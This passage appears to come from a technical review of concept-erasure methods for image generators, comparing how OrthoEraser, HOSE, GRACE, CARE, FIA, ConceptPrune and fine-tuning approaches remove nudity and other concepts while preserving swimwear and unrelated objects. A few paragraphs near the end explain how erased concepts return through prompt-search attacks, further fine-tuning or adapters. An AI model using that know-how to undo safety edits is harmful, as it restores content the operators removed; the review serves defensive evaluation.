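| What the edit subtracts | Detections | CLIP score on COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 646 | 31.34 |
| The nudity features | 17 | 30.87 |
| The part that lies in the protected subspace | 12 | 26.31 |
| The coupled features | 604 | 29.95 |
| The part at right angles to the protected subspace | 5 | 31.33 |

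In the third row, removing only the shared part also left very few detections, which suggests that the protected subspace matters for nudity as well as for harmless content. But the CLIP score fell by five points, so the pictures may have become too poor for the detector to find bodies in them.

We can learn little about the protection by comparing the second row with the last, even if the second row isn't copied from SNCE's paper. When the nudity features are inactive, as they should be for most COCO captions, d is zero and the formula changes nothing, with or without the projection. The protection can therefore explain little of OrthoEraser's much better FID on those captions.

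The projection matters only when the nudity features are active, so a useful test would take permitted prompts that activate them, perhaps for bikinis or classical statues, and compare the pictures with and without the projection. Shi and colleagues show examples where a sensitive prompt still gives nearly the same face, background and lighting after the edit. This is encouraging, but they don't report a test on revealing clothing.

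OrthoEraser also reduced the number of nudity detections on newer models. There were 213 fewer on FLUX.1 Dev, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net, 76 fewer on Show-o2, which handles both text and images, and 183 fewer on AltDiffusion, a multilingual model. The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell by no more than 0.03 on any of them. That small loss is a good sign, but the reductions in detections don't show how much nudity was left.

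### Other ways to protect a subspace

Three other methods use similar geometry. *HOSE* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects the directions that matter most for a collection of ordinary captions. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to confine the edit to the target's own subspace. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduces CARE, which protects a short list of concepts.

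| Method | What it changes | What it tries to protect | Main tests include nudity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrthoEraser | Text activations | Features that shift when nudity features disappear | Yes |
| HOSE | Cross-attention weights | The main directions of COCO captions | Yes |
| GRACE | U-Net activations | Everything outside the target's subspace | Yes |
| CARE | Cross-attention values | A list of chosen concepts | No |

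None of the four papers reports a score for swimwear or other revealing clothing after the removal of nudity.

**HOSE** calculates new key and value weights for cross-attention, as UCE does, but changes them only along directions that the retained captions hardly use. Wei and colleagues measure this use with eigenvalues, which are large for directions in which the caption embeddings have large components. In the deeper layers, the edit may use any direction whose eigenvalue is below 20% of the largest one. Since few COCO captions are about swimwear, a direction for bikinis would probably have a small eigenvalue and be open to editing. An operator could protect it by adding enough swimwear captions to raise its eigenvalue above the threshold.

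When HOSE removed nudity and violence together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the NudeNet count fell from 560 to 116 at a detector threshold of 0.7. Detections of female breasts, genitals, buttocks and anuses fell by 78%, from 285 to 63. Those of armpits, bellies and feet also fell by 78%, from 233 to 51, so there is no sign that HOSE mainly replaced nudes with people in swimwear.

The eigenvalue threshold determines the balance between removal and quality. Using one threshold in every layer, Wei and colleagues got 178 detections and an FID of 31.26 with the strict threshold, and 54 detections and an FID of 40.28 with the loose one. The unedited model's FID was 32.57.

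The detection counts call for some caution. For the unedited model, the number of female breasts detected rises from 216 to 236 when the detector's threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.7, which is impossible if the pictures and the detector are the same. HOSE leaves fewer detections than UCE at a threshold of 0.7, but both leave 45 at 0.8.

In GRACE, Gong and colleagues collect U-Net activations for prompts about the target and find the few directions that account for 99% of the variation. They train small added modules, called adapters, to remove the target, and penalize any change outside these directions. This limits how far the edit can spread, but it doesn't make the directions specific to the target. Nude and bikini pictures, for example, both vary in pose, lighting and the amount of skin they show. Gong and colleagues note that a small number of directions doesn't prove specificity.

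GRACE also uses a gate that strengthens the edit as a larger fraction of the current activation's length lies in the target's subspace. For a layer with 1,280 channels and an eight-dimensional subspace, the gate is half open at a fraction of about 0.11 and almost fully open at 0.2. A bikini picture could easily exceed these values if the subspace includes directions for skin and bodies.

With ordinary prompts, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 43.8% to 11.1% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 31.6% to 10.7% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 30.0% to 12.6% on FLUX.1-schnell. Gong and colleagues measured how well dogs could still be generated after Snoopy was removed, but they give no comparable score for nudity and clothing.

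GRACE has a better rule than FIA for similar targets. It weakens each adapter according to how much its subspace overlaps with those of the other active adapters, but never below half strength. If "naked" and "sexual" had identical adapters, each would work at half strength and together they would have the effect of one at full strength, whereas FIA's formula would remove nothing in the corresponding case.

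**CARE.** Of these methods, CARE gives the operator the most direct way to protect bikinis. Upman and colleagues collect the cross-attention values of several retained concepts, which they call anchors, as the rows of a matrix B. If t is the target's value vector and M is the number of anchors, the direction to remove is

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{T}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of t that the anchors share. When γ is very large, this shrinking is negligible, so CARE removes the raw target direction. As γ goes to zero, CARE approaches a projection like OrthoEraser's.

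The calculation below shows the effect on each vector for the target (0.8, 0.6) and the single anchor (1, 0). It assumes that CARE applies the edit at full strength, although in practice CARE weakens the edit for values that don't resemble the target.

| γ | Length removed from the target | Length removed from the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 100% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 22% |
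| Close to 0 | 60% | 0% |

Upman and colleagues tested CARE on cartoon characters, painters and celebrities, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. After they removed Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise had an FID of 5.89 with CARE and 13.11 with AdaVD, an earlier method that subtracts the raw direction. The CLIP score for Bruce Lee was 18.42 with CARE and 20.67 with AdaVD, so CARE removed him more thoroughly while changing the pictures of Tom Cruise less. CARE did less well on some joint removals. When Snoopy and Mickey Mouse were both targets, Mickey's CLIP score was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD.

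A smaller test on Bruce Lee suggests that protecting bikinis could be difficult. His CLIP score fell to 17.19 with anchors separate from the target, but only to 22.88 with closely related anchors. Protecting the related anchors apparently also protected part of Bruce Lee. Bikinis are closely related to nudity, so using them as anchors may protect part of nudity too.

Results also depend heavily on γ. At 0.2, CARE removed Bruce Lee, but at 0.1 his score was about 30, almost the same as before the edit. An operator who adds bikinis to the anchors should therefore start with a large γ and lower it in small steps, testing nude and swimwear prompts at each step. If nudity returns before the swimwear pictures become acceptable, no value of γ will work with those anchors.

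## Masking many concepts, together or in sequence

An operator who removes nudity from an image generator is usually asked to remove other concepts too, such as violence, the styles of a few living painters or a cartoon character, and new requests come in as people complain. The simplest method, which ConceptPrune uses, is to make a separate mask for each concept and remove every weight that appears in at least one of them (the union of the masks).

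### How fast a union grows

If each mask removes 1% of a layer's weights and the masks are unrelated, a weight survives n masks with probability 0.99^n. The table compares the resulting losses with the two extremes.

| Masks of 1% each | No weights in common | Unrelated masks | Identical masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |

Real masks overlap more than random ones would. The counts that Deng and colleagues published for FIA's ten object masks imply that the union is 22% to 32% smaller than the sum of the masks' sizes. For random masks of the sizes that Deng and colleagues recommend, the union would be about 6% smaller than the sum.

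A smaller union can still do as much harm, because the weights that several masks share are probably useful for many other pictures too. FIA's counting rule keeps the most widely shared weights but does little to protect those that a moderate number of concepts use. If one concept in 20 would select a given weight, the chance that at least one mask contains it is 40% with ten targets and 92% with 50. With 50 targets and α at 0.6, FIA keeps a weight only if it appears in at least 30 masks, and this one would appear in two or three. A long list of targets can therefore remove most weights of this kind, even if portraits or swimwear also depend on them.

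### Five and ten objects at once

Chavhan and colleagues tested the union of ConceptPrune's masks for several objects and compared it with UCE, the closed-form edit. A classifier still found the erased objects in 7% of pictures after ConceptPrune and 4% after UCE. Their figures hardly support their claim that ConceptPrune better preserves the generator's other abilities. The two methods had nearly the same FID on COCO, 17.5 for ConceptPrune and 17.7 for UCE, but ConceptPrune's CLIP score was lower, at 29.9 compared with 31.0. Unedited Stable Diffusion scores 31.3 elsewhere in the paper, so ConceptPrune reduced the CLIP score by over four times as much as UCE did. ConceptPrune's clear advantage was in resisting an attack that searches for prompts to bring the objects back, which succeeded 6% of the time against ConceptPrune and 22% against UCE.

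Deng and colleagues ran a more informative test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because they checked which other objects the model could still generate. They erased five of the ten Imagenette classes (garbage trucks, cassette players, tench, English springers and chain saws) and measured how often the classifier still recognized the other five.

| Object to be kept | Unedited model | ConceptPrune | UCE | FIA |
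|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 93.5% | 48.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% |
| Golf ball | 98.2% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 81.7% |
| Church | 86.9% | 51.0% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| French horn | 98.4% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 86.4% |
| Gas pump | 94.7% | 22.5% | 75.2% | 67.9% |
| Published average | No figure | 52.4% | 71.9% | 76.7% |

All three methods removed the five targets well. The classifier still found them in 2.7% of pictures after ConceptPrune, 5.5% after UCE and 2.1% after FIA. But ConceptPrune damaged the other classes far more than it had when removing one object at a time. In that earlier test, they kept an average accuracy of 85.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gas pumps almost disappeared, although they weren't a target. Three of the five targets are machines, and the model may use some of the same weights for gas pumps, but the test can't confirm this.

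FIA does better, but its mask still reduces recognition of the five objects to be kept. Averaged over the rows, recognition falls about 18 percentage points from the unedited model's 94.3%. FIA's advantage over UCE also depends on the object. FIA is much better for parachutes but worse for churches and gas pumps.

Some of the published averages don't match the rows above them. The rows average 53.7% for ConceptPrune, 72.9% for UCE and 76.4% for FIA, which narrows FIA's lead over UCE from 4.8 points to 3.5. The error is larger for SalUn, the fine-tuning method that trains only selected weights. Deng and colleagues report that the classifier found the erased objects in 22.3% of SalUn's pictures, but their five figures average 15.3%. Correcting this raises SalUn's combined score for removal and preservation from 77.5 to 80.9, close to UCE's 81.7. FIA still has the highest score, at about 86.

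When the researchers erased all ten objects, the classifier found them in 7.3% of pictures after ConceptPrune, 8.6% after UCE and 1.9% after FIA. No Imagenette class was left to preserve, so the CLIP score on COCO captions is the only measure of damage. It fell from 31.42 to 27.93 with ConceptPrune, 29.25 with UCE and 29.56 with FIA. About three-quarters of FIA's lead over ConceptPrune comes from its rule for keeping shared weights, since the score was 28.32 when they removed every weight in FIA's masks, including the shared ones. The rest comes from how FIA selects weights for each mask.

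In a similar test on Stable Diffusion XL, FIA reduced recognition from 91.5% to 3.2%, and UCE reduced it to 12.6%. FID rose from 13.4 to 17.8 with FIA and to 19.9 with UCE. Removing nudity alone had left FID almost unchanged on this model, so removing a longer list of concepts worsened FID here too.

### Whether a longer list weakens removal

The two experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also show how adding five more targets affects the first five. The averages in this table come from the figures for each class.

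| Method | First five still recognized, five targets | First five still recognized, ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| FIA | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| ConceptPrune | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| UCE | 5.5% | 8.4% |
| SalUn | 15.3% | 29.3% |
| ESD | 26.6% | 38.5% |
| SPM | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| AC | 41.1% | 47.5% |
| MACE | 58.5% | 69.8% |

Every method in the table that doesn't zero weights removed the first five objects less completely when the list of targets was longer. This problem was negligible for the two masks. That makes sense for ConceptPrune, because the union of ten masks includes every weight in the union of the first five, so adding targets can't restore weights already zeroed.

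FIA even removed the first five objects more thoroughly, possibly because of its counting rule. When the list grows from five targets to ten, the threshold rises from three masks to six, so FIA removes many weights it would have kept before. General damage to the pictures could also make the objects harder to recognize.

The results for painters are less clear. Deng and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso, Leonardo da Vinci and Dalí together. The average CLIP score for prompts naming the painters was 27.45 after FIA, 27.90 after ConceptPrune and 31.89 after UCE. On ordinary captions, FID was 16.7 with FIA, 18.4 with ConceptPrune and 19.7 with UCE, compared with 14.5 for the unedited model.

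They also report that the edited picture matched its prompt less well than the original in 83.4% of cases with FIA and 44.0% with UCE. Even a slight drop counts as a success, so FIA's figure doesn't mean that the style vanished from 83.4% of the pictures. UCE's figure is hard to reconcile with its average score, which fell by about ten points from the unedited model's 42.1. If only 44% of pictures had a lower score, those pictures must have lost an average of at least 23 points. The unedited model's score may come from different prompts, since the same 42.1 appears in ConceptPrune's paper.

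### Fifty objects

The largest list in Deng and colleagues' tests has 50 objects, made up of the ten Imagenette classes and 40 others from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other 40 include elephants, buses, keyboards, umbrellas and pizza. FIA took 339 seconds to make masks for 30 concepts, and the time grew in proportion to the number of concepts, so 50 should take less than ten minutes.

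Image quality fell for every method as the list grew, but it fell most slowly for FIA. Deng and colleagues conclude that FIA can remove up to 45 objects before quality becomes unacceptable. This limit depends on their own judgment of acceptable quality, and the text gives no FID or CLIP values for it, so another operator might stop much earlier or later. They expect quality to deteriorate when the list reaches the hundreds, because FIA must then remove a larger share of the weights. Chavhan and colleagues give a similar warning about using ConceptPrune to remove a very large number of objects.

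They also found that FIA, UCE and ConceptPrune removed concepts more completely as the number of targets grew. Accumulated damage to the generator would have the same effect, because a generator that can no longer draw anything clearly will also fail to draw elephants, and the classifier will count this as successful removal.

The quality scores, by contrast, overstate the damage, because some of the measured decline comes from removing the targets as intended. Buses, chairs, bottles and pizza are common in COCO captions, so even an edit that removed only the 50 target objects would make many pictures match their captions less well. A fairer test would leave out captions that mention a target.

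Most of the 50 objects are also easy to tell apart. The list includes several dogs and several kinds of vehicle, but removing related concepts together is easier than removing one and keeping another. An operator who wants to remove both German shepherds and golden retrievers can remove the weights they share. Removing nudity, lingerie and sexual poses while keeping swimwear means preserving a concept related to the targets. A score for 45 mostly unlike objects is weak evidence of how many such targets a mask could handle.

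### Masks added one at a time

When a new removal request arrives, an operator can either process the whole list of concepts again (simultaneous removal) or edit the model already in use (sequential removal). For masks, the difference between the two depends on which model the operator uses to calculate the next mask.

If every mask comes from the original model, the order in which concepts are removed doesn't matter. The union of a nudity mask and a Van Gogh mask is the same in either order, so removing the concepts one after the other gives the same weights as removing both at once.

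If the Van Gogh mask is calculated after the nudity weights have been removed, the combined mask can differ from one calculated on the original model, and is usually larger. ConceptPrune's score includes the weight's size as a factor, so a zeroed weight scores zero and can't rank in the top 2% again. The second mask therefore consists of other weights, even where the two concepts share some. Ten 1% masks made this way would remove close to 10% of each layer because they wouldn't overlap. The nudity mask may also have changed the pictures of people that the next calculation uses as a reference. Keeping a copy of the original model and calculating all masks from it is therefore better.

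FIA needs more care because its rule depends on the number of targets. With α at 0.6, FIA keeps a weight only if it appears in at least eight masks, whether there are 12 targets or 13. Suppose a weight appears in seven of the first 12 masks, so FIA removes it. If the thirteenth mask also includes it, the count reaches eight and FIA restores it. Adding umbrellas as the thirteenth target could therefore restore a weight that the generator uses for a painter's style. One weight probably makes no visible difference, but many could, so the operator should retest the earlier targets after each addition.

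SAeUron also does not change the original weights. A new request only adds features to the list that the autoencoder suppresses, so the order of requests should not matter either. Different concepts can still share features, such as the one for heads, whose suppression damaged images of both cats and dogs. This damage can grow as the list gets longer.

### Why repeated fine-tuning fails

Fine-tuning is much more sensitive to the order of requests. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed 12 styles one after another from a Stable Diffusion model, and did the same with 12 objects. They left another 12 styles and eight objects in place to test whether the model could still generate them. For a removed style, the other styles counted as related concepts and the objects as unrelated ones.

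With AC, the method that replaces a concept with a more general one, the first removal worked well. After a few more removals, the model also lost concepts that weren't targets, and after 12 it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Removing all the targets together preserved much more, but each new request then meant starting again from the original model and removing a longer list of concepts.

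To find the cause, Lee and colleagues measured the distance between the edited weights and the original ones. This distance grew sharply when AC removed concepts in sequence and stayed almost constant when it removed them together. They explain the damage with an upper bound. If L is the loss on concepts that should survive, θ₀ the original weights, θ the edited ones and d the distance between them, then

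$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta_0)| \le \lVert g \rVert\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H \rVert\, d^2$$

where g is the gradient of the loss at the original weights and H describes its curvature. If d is small, the damage has to be small too. The reverse doesn't follow, since a long step in a harmless direction may change very little.

Extra training doesn't explain all of the difference. Lee and colleagues stopped each procedure once it had removed 99% of the target pictures, then gave the simultaneous version more concepts until it had taken as many training steps as the sequential one. After both had taken about 2,100 steps, the sequential version had still moved much farther from the original model.

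Masks put a limit on this kind of drift because each weight can move only once, from its original value to zero. Twelve masks with no weights in common, each moving the model the same distance, would together move it √12, or about 3.5, times as far as one mask, whereas twelve equally long fine-tuning updates in the same direction would move it 12 times as far as one update. A union of masks can still be unsafe, as the gas pumps show.

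### Keeping related concepts through a sequence

Lee and colleagues tried to limit the drift by penalizing large updates, by training only the weights that mattered most for the current target, or by removing each concept separately and merging the resulting models. All of these helped, and merging preserved the most overall. But unrelated concepts always survived better than related ones. Removing the style Abstractionism damaged other styles more the closer their text embeddings were to its own. If this pattern holds, a long series of edits that begins with "naked" should hurt "bikini" more than "bus".

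A projection method preserved related concepts best, with the highest accuracy for them in both the style and object sequences. It uses a language model to list concepts close to the target, then removes from each update the part that would change those concepts' keys and values in cross-attention. To a first approximation, the keys and values stay the same. Merging and selective training preserved unrelated concepts slightly better in the object test. Lee and colleagues recommend combining the projection with selective training.

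An operator could add swimwear to the protected concepts, with the same drawback as OrthoEraser's projection. Lee and colleagues tested styles and objects, not nudity, so their results don't show whether the part that remains would be enough to remove nudity.

They also moved gradually from the original weights to edited ones and found that, for many concepts, the pictures stayed the same until the concept suddenly disappeared. This makes merging harder, because averaging ten edited models can leave each removal too weak to have any effect. For example, if a concept disappears at 60% of the full edit, an average that keeps only 50% of that edit may show the concept as clearly as before.

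Lee and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic study of removing concepts in sequence from image generators. *Continual Unlearning for Foundational Text-to-Image Models without Generalization Erosion* (2025) had already proposed a method for doing this. The method keeps a small memory of other content and uses it at each step to preserve the model's earlier abilities.

### A mask that changes during training

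*Sculpting Memory* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also uses masks for lists of concepts, but these masks, like SalUn's, only limit which weights training can change. In the main version, training can change half of the cross-attention weights at any given time.

The method first adds up each weight's gradients during a short warm-up and opens the weights with the largest totals for training. From time to time, it closes some of them and opens others whose totals have grown, because the best weights for removing the sixth concept may not be the best for the first. The share it swaps starts at a chosen value, falls to half of that midway through training and reaches zero at the end.

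The training objective replaces each target with a broader or opposite concept, such as "fish" for "tench" and "fully clothed" for "naked". To stop earlier targets from returning, another term compares the current model with a copy saved after the previous removal. As printed, this term compares only their predictions for the replacement concepts. It keeps the model's response to "fish" steady but protects only indirectly against tench returning, because it doesn't measure the response to "tench".

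On Stable Diffusion 1.4, changing the mask during training roughly halved how often a classifier still found removed objects in the pictures, compared with a fixed mask. After the removal of the ten Imagenette objects, the classifier found them in 8.4% of pictures with the changing mask and 17.5% with the fixed one. After the removal of three objects, the figures were 9.3% and 19.4%, and the changing mask preserved 90.0% accuracy on the other seven.

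*Sculpting Memory* left 47 of 743 NudeNet detections when it removed "naked" and "sexual". Of these, 33 were body parts that a bikini leaves bare (armpits, bellies and feet), and only 12 were explicit (female breasts, buttocks or genitals). FIA left only 32 detections, but 21 were explicit and ten were parts that a bikini leaves bare. *Sculpting Memory* therefore better suits an operator who wants to keep swimwear, although these counts are small and neither test included prompts for swimwear.

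The method still failed in Lee and colleagues' longer sequences, which went up to 12 removals. Like AC, it did well on the first request but then quickly lost other concepts. This failure is consistent with the good result after three removals, but it suggests that changing the mask isn't enough when the weights keep moving away from the original model.

### Revival after later training

A removed concept can also return when nobody is trying to restore it. People who download an open model often train it further, for example on their own products or a favourite style. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) warned that this can cause a generator to reacquire a forgotten concept. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) trained edited models on ten new concepts in sequence. Their tests covered golf balls, Van Gogh's style, celebrities and explicit content, and they used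 GPT-4o to find concepts related to the removed ones. They found that removed concepts returned after fine-tuning, even when the training prompts were general or unrelated to the concept.

Their tentative explanation concerns methods that map the target to another concept. Masking doesn't use a replacement concept, so it is uncertain whether masked concepts would return as easily or for the same reason. But setting a weight to zero doesn't by itself prevent it from growing again.

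The earlier example of a small layer shows how this could happen. Its units had the values 2 and 1 and their weights to the first output were 3 and 0.5, so masking the first weight reduced that output from 6.5 to 0.5. Suppose a swimwear shop then trains the model on its catalogue, which contains no nude pictures, and the same unit values should now give an output of 5. The gradient for each weight is the error times the value of its unit, so the zeroed weight can still grow. It grows twice as fast as the other weight because its unit's value is twice as large. By the time the error is gone, the weights are 1.8 and 1.4, and the first has regained 60% of its original value.

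The shop could reapply the mask after every training step to keep the first weight at zero. In the example, the second weight would then grow from 0.5 to 5 and produce the same output. Training can compensate in many more ways in a real model, so a fixed mask makes revival harder but not impossible. Many people also train adapters, small matrices whose product is added to the original weights. An adapter can restore what the mask removed without changing any zeros in the saved model.

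Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune against Concept Inversion, an attack that searches for a new text representation that makes the generator draw an erased object. The classifier recognized the four erased objects in an average of 4.5% of pictures made under this attack, compared with 71.7% for UCE and 74.5% for ESD. Evidently, few inputs that the attack can find make the masked model draw these objects. But the attack changes only the input, not the model's weights, so the test doesn't show whether the model could learn to draw them again.

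An operator can test this before releasing a masked model by training one copy on ordinary photographs and another on swimwear, then repeating the nudity test on both at several points during the training. Training the unedited model in the same way would show whether the training itself makes nudity more common. If nudity returned much faster with swimwear than with ordinary photographs, this would suggest that the training was rebuilding weights that nudity and swimwear share.

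### Methods designed for long lists

Lu and colleagues designed MACE in 2024 to remove up to 100 concepts, twice as many as in FIA's largest test. It adjusts cross-attention and trains a small adapter for each concept, then combines the adapters. Their celebrity test is in one way closer to the nudity problem than the 50-object test is, because the generator has to distinguish between faces, while much of the object test only requires telling apart things as different as an umbrella and an elephant.

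However, MACE does poorly in comparisons by rival teams. The classifier still found the ten Imagenette objects in 78.2% of pictures in Deng and colleagues' test and 73.2% in Li, Xiao and colleagues' test. The two results aren't really independent, because several researchers worked on both papers, and the settings may suit some methods better than others. MACE did much better in its own paper, so these figures are weak evidence about how it would handle a long list of concepts when set up carefully.

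Closed-form edits such as UCE are the other main option for long lists of concepts. Deng and colleagues measured about one minute per concept for UCE, 1.4 minutes for FIA and almost two hours for MACE. But when Lu and colleagues used UCE to remove 100 painters' styles, it badly damaged ordinary pictures.

Newer closed-form methods, including SPEED and ScaPre, try to correct this. SPEED preserved neighbouring animals well when it removed cats. ScaPre comes from *Forget Many, Forget Right* (2026), which has the same first author as the FIA paper. Deng and colleagues mention both methods but leave them out of their object-removal comparisons. They argue that such methods depend on precomputed text embeddings and that changing the weights directly can reduce image quality. The second objection also applies to FIA, which changes weights directly.

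FIA's lead over UCE and MACE therefore doesn't show that masking is the best choice for a long list of concepts. The most useful comparison would test FIA, SPEED and ScaPre with the same targets, related concepts to preserve, and prompts. For an operator removing nudity, it should report results for swimwear separately after every few concepts are added to the list.
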